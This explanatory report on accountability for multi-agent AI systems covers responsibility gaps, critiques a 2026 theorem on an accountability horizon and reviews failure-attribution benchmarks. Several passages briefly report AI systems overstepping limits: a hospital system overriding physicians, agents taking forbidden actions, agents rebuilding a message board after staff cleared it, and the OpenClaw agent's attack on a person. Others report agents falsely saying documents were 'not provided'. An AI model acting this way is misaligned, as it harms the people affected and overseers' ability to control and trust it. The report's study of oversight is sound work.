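Operators don't always take the blame for a system's failures. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and its technicians largely escaped blame. Elish notes that by the time the accidents became widely known, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced them to the software.

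With hundreds of agents, approval records could make misplaced blame more likely. A reviewer with two seconds per decision would have 12,000 approvals under their name each day. After an accident, the record would show that the reviewer had authorised the harmful action, but not that they had no realistic chance of judging it.

### What an overseer needs to be accountable

An overseer needs to know enough to explain what the agents did. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest that organisations check this by giving reviewers a sample of finished cases and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and when someone could have intervened. Reviewers who can't do this couldn't give a court or regulator a useful explanation either, even if they had approved every step.

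People supervising agents also need time to act. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that the time available to remote supervisors is consistently among the best predictors of whether they take over successfully, and often matters more than experience. Greater agent autonomy can shorten that time and increase the number of agents each person supervises. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents' speed and volume already exceed what the legally responsible person can control, especially when that person answers for many agents.

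A reviewer also needs the power to stop an agent, but that may not be enough. A reviewer who can reject a payment but can't reduce the number of agents or demand more time has no control over the conditions that make mistakes likely. Someone with authority over those conditions should be accountable for them.

The Observer piece recommends naming one person for each system and giving them the authority to change it or shut it down. This person would answer for the system as a manager answers for a team without reading every email. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because agents can't be called to account as a manager's staff can. That person therefore has nobody below them to share responsibility with unless other people also supervise the agents.

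A named owner is also responsible only within one organisation. The Observer piece describes a hypothetical case in which a patient receives the wrong medicine after one agent helps with the diagnosis, another writes the prescription, a pharmacy's agent dispenses the medicine and a drone delivers it. Even if each company had an owner and a complete record of its own agent's work, there might be no record of what one agent passed to the next.

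## Can a system become so autonomous that no one can fairly be held accountable?

A company can name one person to answer for its agents, but that person may object that they could neither predict nor prevent what the agents did. If everyone else involved can say the same, there may seem to be a responsibility gap, where someone should be blamed for the harm but nobody deserves to be. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether such gaps exist, and a 2026 theorem is meant to show how much autonomy it takes to create one.

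### A lift that learns

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 article about machines that keep learning while people use them. In one of its examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to passenger traffic, and one leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted the delay.

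Matthias's argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it follows, in response to people and situations that its maker can't foresee.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can therefore predict or prevent everything the machine does. Supervision doesn't help if the machine works too fast or has information that the supervisor lacks.
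4. For some of the machine's actions, then, it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

The manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, so operators are responsible for how they use it, and the manufacturer is responsible if it behaves differently. No manual can describe how a machine that rewrites its own rules will behave. Matthias also thinks society needs such machines too much to give them up.

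The argument is weakest where it treats an unpredictable action as an uncontrollable one. The manufacturer could not have predicted this particular delay, but it could have known that a learning lift would sometimes strand somebody. A rule that no call may wait longer than five minutes would have prevented the delay. Matthias considers this kind of statistical knowledge in a footnote and dismisses it because it is no guarantee against errors. But blame doesn't usually depend on a guarantee. We blame a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child, even though the driver couldn't have predicted which child would step into the road, or whether any would. In another footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Later replies give that idea much more weight.

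### A weapon that chooses its targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers a case with far more at stake, in which an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. It has reasons for the attack, but none that could justify it. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

Sparrow doubts that anyone could fairly be held responsible in the pilot's place. The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and the more the weapon learns for itself, the more blaming them resembles blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer is easier to blame, because officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. But this weapon hit the target it chose, and the officer did not choose that target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it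 could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. An army would then have to care about losing it as much as about losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions to escape their commander's control but don't understand enough to bear full responsibility. He argues that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Without such a person, the army wrongs either the victims or the officer it blames. Having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to abandon this as combat gets faster.

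The comparison with child soldiers suggests that people can be held accountable for actions they don't directly control, though Sparrow resists this conclusion. A commander who arms children doesn't control each shot they fire, but most people would blame the commander for what followed, because nobody should let a child make such decisions.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people in this debate have treated several problems as one. They distinguish four forms of responsibility that AI can weaken.

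| Form of responsibility | What it involves | How a gap can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong | An automated car causes an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor can't explain a diagnosis that came from software |
| Public accountability | Officials explaining their decisions to a public forum | A private contractor can't or won't say why its software made mistakes about welfare benefits |
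| Active responsibility | Recognising a duty to prevent harm and acting on it | Engineers think only about a product's technical benefits |

Matthias and Sparrow mainly discuss culpability. Accountability in Bovens's sense can exist without culpability, because a company can explain a failure to a court and accept a penalty even if none of its employees deserves blame. A hospital manager may also deserve blame for buying software she knew was unsafe without being accountable to patients, who are in no position to question her.

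Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a gap can appear even when a machine doesn't learn, since large bureaucracies produced gaps in culpability long before AI. The four gaps can also reinforce one another. For example, people who can reliably avoid blame have less reason to prevent harm.

### Does the gap exist, and does it matter?

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new kinds of technology. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that either a harm is blameless, so no blame is missing, or someone is indirectly to blame, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. In the lift example, the manufacturer is at fault unless it took every reasonable precaution, in which case the executive had bad luck.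 For them, the real problem is whether people build machines with a morally acceptable level of risk.

Peter Königs accepted in 2022 that responsibility gaps may arise but argued that they are not very worrying. In his view, a machine's autonomy doesn't excuse anyone who was negligent, reckless or malicious, so a gap can remain only where everyone took care. People therefore still have a reason to be careful, despite the common worry that they will stop trying to prevent harm if nobody can blame them for it.

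Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is mostly a point about words, because it doesn't show that anyone deserved the missing blame. His more substantial objection is that if a machine really makes its own choices, its makers can't foresee or limit them, so asking whether they took enough care is pointless. On this view, it would make no difference whether a murderous robot came from Disney or the Taliban.

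Developers and deployers have a great deal of influence over how today's agents behave, even though they can't predict that behaviour in detail. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, one extra instruction to check for authorisation prevented almost all forbidden actions. Champagne could accept this, because he says that only autonomy resembling free will creates a responsibility gap, and that nobody has built such a machine. His disagreement with Königs is therefore about hypothetical robots.

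For existing systems, the most useful reply is to examine the decision to deploy them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a properly trained and informed commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission can deserve blame for that decision if the system unlawfully kills civilians. The same goes for a car company's manager, or the head of a road safety agency, who lets a vehicle onto public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict what it will do. The unpredictability is then one reason to blame them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are more hesitant about blaming developers, who have less say in such decisions.

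This reply needs a standard for when deployment is reasonable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller pointed out in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would accept autonomous machines on similar terms, provided failures are as rare as is technically feasible and the risks are fairly distributed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that reasonable care is well understood for bridges but still disputed for AI. They also warn against letting engineers alone set the standard, because experts may sincerely believe they did enough when the public would disagree.

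When agents from many deployers interact, they could cause harm even if every deployer met a sensible standard. Each may have tested its own agent thoroughly but been unable to test it with all the agents it would meet. In that case no one seems to be culpable, but this doesn't depend on the agents being autonomous. The Amazon booksellers' programs each followed a fixed rule, and together they still produced a price that neither seller wanted.

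Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones.

### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to settle the matter with mathematics. They model a group of people and AI agents as a network that shows whose output influences whom. For each type of outcome, the members of the group receive shares of responsibility. A fair division has to meet four conditions:

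1. Attributability: a member can have a share only if its action affects the probability of the outcome.
2. Foreseeability: a member's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome given its own action and what it knows. Someone who could foresee the outcome with a probability of 30% can carry at most 30% of the responsibility.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one member's share must reach some minimum, so that a division can't give everyone a negligible amount.
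4. Completeness: the shares must add up to 100%.

In the theorem, an agent's "compound autonomy" is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent does something its human supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is the fraction of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that would remain if we knew the supervisor's beliefs. An agent with an executive autonomy of 0.30 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.85 has a compound autonomy of 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255. Λ is the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents that share a loop with at least one person.

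The proof depends on a claim about loops that contain both people and AI. Each agent acts partly on beliefs that the others can't see, and by the data processing inequality, this limits what anyone in the loop can know about the outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ.

Now let C be the smallest loop containing both people and AI, let |C| be its number of members, and take an outcome that only those members can affect. Write ρᵢ for member i's share. The contradiction takes three lines:

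Σ ρᵢ = 1, because outsiders get no share and the shares must be complete.

ρᵢ ≤ 1 − Λ for every member, by foreseeability.

Therefore 1 ≤ |C| × (1 − Λ), which means Λ ≤ 1 − 1/|C|.

The conditions can't all hold if Λ is above 1 − 1/|C|, a threshold Tibebu and Shemtaga call the accountability horizon. Above it, a fraction 1 − |C| × (1 − Λ) of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The proof doesn't use the non-vacuity condition.

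### A hospital and a trading firm

The first worked example is a hospital with five physicians and three AI systems. One system makes diagnoses, another recommends treatments and a third allocates resources. The diagnostic system informs the treatment system, a physician reviews the recommendation, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic system. This loop has three members, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. The diagnostic system scores 0.255 and the treatment system scores 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175, so Λ is 0.175, well below the threshold. Each member could carry up to 82.5% of the responsibility, so the three shares could easily cover all of it.

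These calculations give shares to software as well as to people. Since a program can't be accountable, it seems more sensible to divide responsibility only among the people. The loop contains only one physician, whose share can't exceed 82.5%. At least 17.5% would then belong to nobody, even in the example that Tibebu and Shemtaga consider safe.

The second example has ten traders and compliance officers and eight trading agents. The smallest loop with both people and AI again has three members, and Λ is 0.621. Together the members can carry up to 3 × 37.9%, or 113.7%, of the responsibility, so the system is just below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga then make every agent more autonomous by moving each score a fifth of the way towards full autonomy. Λ rises to 0.700 and each member can carry at most 30%, which leaves 10% of the responsibility unassigned.

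All of these scores are invented. A real firm would have to estimate them from approval records and from comparisons of people's and agents' predictions. An error of 0.03 in each of an agent's two scores would be enough to put the original trading system on the wrong side of the threshold.

The practical conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that no amount of auditing or transparency can resolve the conflict at a fixed level of autonomy, but their measure treats an agent as less autonomous when its supervisor understands it better. For example, an agent with scores of 0.90 and 0.78 has a compound autonomy of 0.70, the product of the two. If better monitoring reduces the second score to 0.72, compound autonomy falls to 0.65, below the threshold for a loop of three. They accept that transparency can work this way, but they count it as a reduction in autonomy.

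### Knowing little about a likely outcome

A more serious problem is the proof's assumption that having limited information about an outcome limits the probability someone can assign to it. The proof shows, at most, that members of the loop have limited information. But if an outcome occurs 95% of the time, someone with no special information can still foresee it with a probability of 95%.

Suppose three members of a fully autonomous loop each have some influence on such an outcome. Each could carry up to 95% of the responsibility, and equal shares of one-third would satisfy the first, second and fourth conditions. The third would also hold unless the minimum share was above one-third. According to the theorem, however, none of them can foresee the outcome at all, so 100% of the responsibility is unassigned. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability,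 but the step that sets the limit of 1 − Λ leaves it out.

A corrected theorem would therefore have to specify how common the outcome is. In a loop of three whose members have no special information, the shares fall short only if the outcome occurs less than a third of the time. Most serious harms are much rarer than that, so the conflict would remain for them, but autonomy would no longer be the main explanation. If a treatment error kills one patient in 10,000 and nobody can tell which patient is at risk, three people together could carry only 0.03% of the responsibility, even with no AI involved.

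The same example undermines the claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold. Low autonomy raises the limit on how much people could foresee, but they may still foresee less than that. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this problem by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 100%.

### Should a probability limit a share of responsibility?

The conflict over rare harms comes from the foreseeability condition, which is hard to defend. Suppose someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills him. The shooter could foresee only a one-in-six chance of the death. Under the condition, at least 83% of the responsibility would belong to nobody, although the shooter chose to take the risk and nobody else was involved.

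The condition wrongly treats how likely a harm was as a measure of how much of it a person should answer for. Tibebu and Shemtaga support it with a theory of proportional liability, under which a defendant pays according to the probability that their action caused the harm. That differs from the probability, before the action, that the harm would happen. Once the stranger is dead, it is practically certain that the shot killed him, however unlikely his death was beforehand. Foresight matters to blame because people should take reasonable care over risks they know or ought to know about, and someone can fail completely in that duty even when the risk is one in a thousand.

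Completeness is also debatable, because some harms are accidents, and assigning all of the responsibility for them would mean blaming people unfairly. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider requiring only a fraction γ of the responsibility to have an owner, which changes the threshold to 1 − γ/|C|. If 10% can be left unassigned in a loop of three, the threshold rises to 0.70, the same level as the more autonomous trading system.

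Responsibility can overlap. If two people plan a murder together, each can be fully responsible for it. Similarly, Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to one. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention the legal rule that a victim may claim the whole loss from any one of several defendants, but this rule fits overlapping responsibility at least as well as it fits shares that add up to 100%.

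### Longer loops and loops without people

The theorem's threshold rises with the length of the smallest loop, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten, so the theorem does not show that larger systems are harder to hold to account. With Λ at 0.70, a loop of two leaves 40% of the responsibility unassigned, a loop of three leaves 10%, and a loop of four leaves none. The fourth member adds another 30% to the responsibility the group can carry, although nobody in the loop foresees any more than before.

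This is the reverse of the problem of many hands, in which more contributors make responsibility harder to place. The non-vacuity condition partly corrects this. If somebody must carry at least 5% of the responsibility, the system can't have a Λ above 0.95, however long the loop is. But because Λ is the lowest score, adding a simple program with no autonomy to a loop with a person would reduce Λ to zero. The theorem would then imply no conflict, although the other agents' behavior would be no easier to foresee.

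The theorem doesn't cover loops made up only of AI agents. *The Accountability Horizon* opens with a hospital system that reallocates ventilators against the physicians' instructions, after which a patient dies. In the worked example, however, the resource-allocation system forms a loop only with the treatment system, another AI agent. Its score of 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32 therefore doesn't count, and the theorem doesn't apply to the case that motivates it. The theorem also doesn't cover the message board used by OpenAI's agents, for the same reason.

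The theorem also assumes that every loop is damped, with a gain below one. That excludes runaway loops such as the one between the booksellers, where the outcome was hardest to connect with anyone's intentions.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their results on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. No exceptions were possible, because the program calculated the unassigned share with the formula from the proof, which is positive exactly when Λ is above the threshold. They acknowledge that the simulations check only the model's internal consistency, not how well it describes real systems.

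### Unaccountability by design

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that some arrangements of people, technology and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They treat being accountable as a status that institutions confer, like being a company director. Nobody can have that status if the arrangement contains no one who can explain the conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences.

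An analysis of 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals identified 20 conditions that contribute to gaps in accountability. Some are technical, such as decisions that nobody can explain. Others are organisational, such as managers who are responsible on paper but have no authority to intervene. A third group concerns attitudes and incentives, including companies that profit from secrecy. Two conditions appeared only in the interviews. One was that the people building and running AI systems often didn't know which standards applied to them. The other was that an AI system can't be punished, which interviewees asserted without giving legal or philosophical reasons.

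Nguyen and colleagues turned the conditions into 20 diagnostic questions and applied them to OpenClaw, the open-source software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. They found 17 of the 20 conditions present. The agent had a humanlike identity on several websites, but its operator could not be identified for more than a week. During that time, only the agent was visible, and it could not be accountable.

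The total does not measure how unaccountable a system is. Three of the questions ask whether the AI is a legal person, has the characteristics of a natural person, and can learn from consequences as a responsible person would. The answer to all three would also be no for a pocket calculator. Nguyen and colleagues tested one system, using three public sources, and note that they chose an unusually autonomous example.

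Their phrase "regardless of effort" is also too strong for their argument. It applies only as long as the arrangement stays the same, and they say that most of the 20 conditions could in principle be changed. They think no reform can make software capable of remorse or of experiencing punishment. That is a good reason not to hold software accountable. As one of their interviewees put it, "If a dog bites you, you are not going to sue the dog." But a person or a company can still answer for what the software does.

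In the OpenClaw case, a rule requiring operators to register with the website where their agents post could have identified someone to hold accountable without making the agent less autonomous. The theorem treats autonomy itself as the obstacle, so Nguyen and colleagues' explanation fits this incident better. Their explanation also suggests that some companies might oppose a remedy because they benefit from the present arrangement.

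### Answering as a group

Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that, in systems above their threshold, groups as well as individuals should carry responsibility. In the trading example, the loop as a whole would take on the missing 10%. They leave the details to later work, but they show that the conflict disappears if it is enough for the group together, rather than each member individually, to have affected the outcome. They associate this approach with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, which treat responsibility as relational.

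Responsibility among several people can be shared or collective. When it is shared, each person still answers for their own part. Either bookseller, for example, could have set a price ceiling and can fairly be held accountable for not doing so. When responsibility is collective, the group itself answers.

Collective responsibility works best for an organised group. A company can answer for an outcome that no employee intended because it has leaders who can speak for it, records to examine and money to lose. Dennis Thompson's objection to blaming whole organisations still applies, because individuals who made bad decisions can hide behind the company. But a court that holds a company accountable can also examine what particular managers knew and did, and so can the company itself.

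The companies whose agents happen to meet in a market have no common leadership or budget, and nobody can explain the joint outcome on behalf of them all. They could organise in advance, for instance if a marketplace required every deployer to accept common limits, contribute to a compensation fund and recognise a body that investigates failures. This would suit cases in which no company can prevent the harm alone. When twenty streaming services inflate the same chart, asking one of them to withdraw achieves little, but it is fair to ask each to accept a common limit.

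A compensation fund alone would not provide accountability, because it could pay victims without finding anyone at fault. Matthias noted that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. The investigating body would also need the power to obtain records from every company involved so that it could explain what went wrong.

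## Can investigators trace a harm back through many agents?

An investigating body with the power to demand every company's records may still find that the records don't exist or don't fit together. Suppose a clinic's agent prescribes 5 mg of a drug, a pharmacy's agent dispenses 50 mg, and the patient falls ill. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator would need to know:

- which agents took part, and for whom each one acted
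- what each agent had permission to do, and who gave it that permission
- every message between the agents, as sent and as received
- every use of a tool, such as a database query, and its result
- which version of the model, instructions and software each agent was running

Versions matter because companies update their agents often. The agent an investigator tests a month later may behave differently from the one that dispensed the drug.

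### The gap between two logs

The clinic's log might show that its agent sent "5 mg", while the pharmacy's log shows that its agent received "50 mg". Software between the two companies may have changed the number, or one company may have edited its log afterwards. A digital signature could help settle this where neither log alone can, because it matches only the exact text the sender signed. If the pharmacy has a message for 50 mg with the clinic's valid signature, the error came from the clinic's side.

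Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. The communication protocol did not reconcile the records that two agents kept. Some final records no longer linked an action to the instruction that authorised it. Agents also reported documents as "not provided" when they had never contacted the agent that held them. An outsider can't distinguish such a mistake from a lie without records of what the agent did.

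A complete set of messages shows what an agent received, but not whether it used the information properly. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. When Guo and colleagues gave an investigating model a map of which steps depended on which, the results were mixed. Adding an assessment of how agents had used their information raised the rate at which it found the faulty step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

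### Replaying events with one change

Counterfactual attribution asks whether a harm would still have happened if one action had been different. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a version of this test for teams of agents that fail a task:

1. Keep everything before the suspicious action unchanged.
2. Replace that action with a correct one.
3. Let the later steps adjust to the change.
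4. If the team now succeeds, call the original action a "decisive error".
5. If several actions pass this test, choose the earliest.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. At step 12 an agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16 another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. Correcting either step 16 or step 19 would have produced the right answer, so the test selects step 16, the earlier of the two.

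Investigators who attribute a failure to its earliest error tend to blame whoever made the error rather than anyone who should have caught it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) re-examined the failures collected by Zhang and colleagues. In 58.7% of them, an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent through the decisive error and was not blamed.

### When a replay gives the wrong answer

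Because agents' outputs are random, a single replay provides very little evidence about what caused a harm. Suppose a faulty instruction leads to harm in 30% of runs and a correct one in 10%. If an investigator corrects the instruction and replays the events once, the harm will disappear 90% of the time. But it would also disappear 70% of the time if the investigator changed nothing.

With 100 replays of each version, the investigator could estimate the 20-point difference to within about 11 points. That would show that the instruction raised the risk, but it wouldn't show that the instruction caused this particular harm, since about a third of the harms might have happened anyway. Rare harms are even harder to trace, because a harm that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 replays.

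Developers can remove much of the randomness by fixing a model's settings. Du and Chen also had to run their replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because processing several requests together changes how the computer rounds numbers. Investigators rarely have that much control over a commercial model they reach through the internet.

Replaying an incident without one agent's action can also fail to identify any agent as a cause. If two agents each send a command that would start a dangerous machine, the machine still starts when either command is cancelled, so the replays implicate neither agent. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility counts how many other changes are needed before one agent's action becomes decisive. Here the only change needed is cancelling the other command, so each agent's degree of responsibility is one half.

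Other agents may also react when investigators replay events with one agent's actions changed. For example, one of OpenAI's agents set up the main message board in July 2026. If a replay removes that agent and keeps the others' behaviour fixed, there is no board. If the others can react, one of them might well set up a board, as happened within days after staff cleared the first one. Letting the agents react is more realistic, but it requires access to all of them, and in a market they belong to rival companies.

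Omissions are hard to trace by replay because there is no action to replace. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used replays to label the decisive steps in a customer-service test. When the agent had failed to make a necessary change, the paper labeled the point where it gave up as the decisive step. Someone has to decide what an agent should have done, and when, before a replay can test whether the omission mattered.

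### Dividing a joint harm

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, can also divide a harm. Suppose agent A prepares a fraudulent payment that needs only one approval, and agents B and C both approve it. To calculate each agent's share, investigators consider every order in which the three could act and record whose action completes the harm in each.

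| Order | Agent that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. B and C get 1/6 each. If investigators had replayed events with one agent removed at a time, they would have blamed only A, because either B's or C's approval was enough without the other.

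For n agents, agent i's share is

Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, and v is 1 if the harm happens when only that group acts and 0 otherwise. The shares add up to the whole harm, but the number of groups doubles with each agent. Three agents form eight groups, counting the empty one, and 30 form more than a billion, so large systems need estimates from a sample.

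The shares also depend on how the investigator counts agents. If B's owner runs a second copy of B that also approves the payment, A's share rises to 3/4 and C's falls by half to 1/12, although neither A nor C did anything different.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic examined such methods in 2021 for agents that make a series of decisions together. They showed that an agent that starts making better decisions can receive more blame under the Shapley value. The Banzhaf index, a related measure that gives every group equal weight, can assign agents too much blame. Their own method avoids both problems by leaving some of the blame unassigned.

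### How often automated tracing succeeds

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems to create a benchmark called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, about 27 minutes per run. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels and settled these by discussion rather than by replaying the events. Zhang and colleagues then tested three simple automated methods. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step.

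Later methods did much better, and most of the progress in finding the right step had come by the end of 2025. In 2026, Deng and colleagues reported the best overall result, using a model that maps how information and errors pass from step to step. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) report separate scores for teams designed by an algorithm and for a more complex team designed by people. Bakish and colleagues report that RAFFLES, a 2025 method, found the right step in 51.6% of cases on the algorithm-designed teams. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also reports tests on LongRCA, a collection of much longer runs.

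| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 184 in Who&When | Best of the first three methods, Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| All 184 in Who&When | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Teams designed by an algorithm | Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Team designed by people | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| LongRCA, 156 steps on average | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |

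The hand-designed team's runs averaged about 52 steps, compared with nine for the others. There were only 58 of these longer runs, so small differences in that row mean little. Bakish and colleagues found the right step in 29.3% of them, which is two fewer runs than Liao and colleagues. An earlier method running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 36.2% when Luo and colleagues gave it the correct answer to each task.

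Some of the improvement since those first tests comes from fixing near misses. When Deng and colleagues gave a newer model, GLM-5.2, the whole log, it chose the exact step in only 17.9% of cases but came within one step in 46.7%. The log's layout can matter as much as the tracing method. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on the algorithm-designed teams rose from 19.8% to 45.2%.

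Methods with these scores are useful for debugging, where a wrong guess wastes some of an engineer's time. Deng and colleagues used their diagnoses to revise agents' written instructions and improved accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 points. Such diagnoses would be poor evidence in a dispute over compensation, because even the best method identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases.

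Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but the test is also much easier. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known. Deng and colleagues found the faulty step in 80.3% of the 300 runs they tested. But GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% when simply given the whole log, about four times its score on the original benchmark.

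Inserted errors can also leave traces that have nothing to do with the harm. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined two of the eight text-based systems in Who&When Pro. A simple word-counting program that read each step in isolation found the faulty step in 100% of runs from one system and 95% from the other. In the first system, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on this system scored nearly 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when later steps also contained reasoning. Models without that training lost at most nine points, so the problem mainly affects investigators trained on such data.

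### Finding what went wrong

Naming an agent doesn't always identify what needs fixing. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues sorted failures into 14 types. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that their collection covers 1,642 runs from seven software frameworks. The types fall into three categories:

- System design problems, such as an agent that ignores its instructions, repeats completed steps or has no rule for when to stop.
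- Misalignment between agents, such as withholding information, ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask about an unclear request.
- Verification problems, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

If an agent repeats the same step 50 times, a tracing method may correctly identify that agent, but the person who omitted a stopping rule is better able to prevent the repetition from happening again. A missing rule doesn't appear in the log as anyone's action, so investigators also need the system's design documents.

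### Three ways to gather better evidence

Benchmarks use the logs that agents already produce. Three proposals would change what agents record, though some have been built and tested more than others.

In Du and Chen's system, Audita, each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states its intended effect. The system seals these messages in batches so anyone can detect later changes. After a harm, it discards commands that never took effect, calculates a degree of responsibility for the rest and checks each finding by replay. It reports separately whether an agent had a duty, whether it broke that duty and whether the breach made a difference.

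Hu and colleagues focus on what investigators should be able to calculate from the records. They define a party's causal contribution as the probability of harm with its decisions minus the probability without them. This contribution counts towards responsibility only if a reasonably informed party in the same role could have foreseen the harm, so a company can't avoid responsibility by failing to look for risks. Any remaining responsibility falls to institutions that could have closed the gap, such as regulators and certifiers. A "responsibility tensor", essentially a three-dimensional table, lists each party's share for each harm and each kind of responsibility, such as legal or ethical. However, the conditions fix only the ratio between the parties' shares, so they don't determine how much responsibility is left for institutions.

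*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a system that traces responsibility and also intervenes. It keeps a tamper-evident record of events, checks for harmful patterns and estimates each agent's responsibility using Shapley values calculated from a sample of groups of agents. It then changes the rewards or behaviour of the agents with the highest estimated responsibility, or limits their communication.

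| Proposal | How its authors tested it | Access it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Du and Chen | 1,440 runs of a team solving maths problems, plus simulated robot accidents | Exact replay of every agent, all communication on the record, and no stolen signing keys |
| Hu and colleagues | Preliminary experiments on estimating causal contributions while agents are running | Records of the whole run and a list of who is responsible for each component |
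| Alqithami | 87,480 simulated runs, mostly with up to 100 agents | Event data from all agents and the power to change how they behave |

On the maths problems, Du and Chen measured the total difference between the reported and true degrees of responsibility. Audita's error was 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the Shapley value and 0.589 for a language model that read the log. Part of this advantage arises because the "true" values used the same definition of responsibility as Audita. The Who&When benchmark is a fairer test, but nobody can replay its runs. A version of Audita that only read the logs identified the right agent in 40.8% of the benchmark's cases, no better than simple methods using the same model.

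Their result on blameless accidents depends less on that definition. In 300 simulated accidents without a culprit, Audita never named one, while the language models did every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

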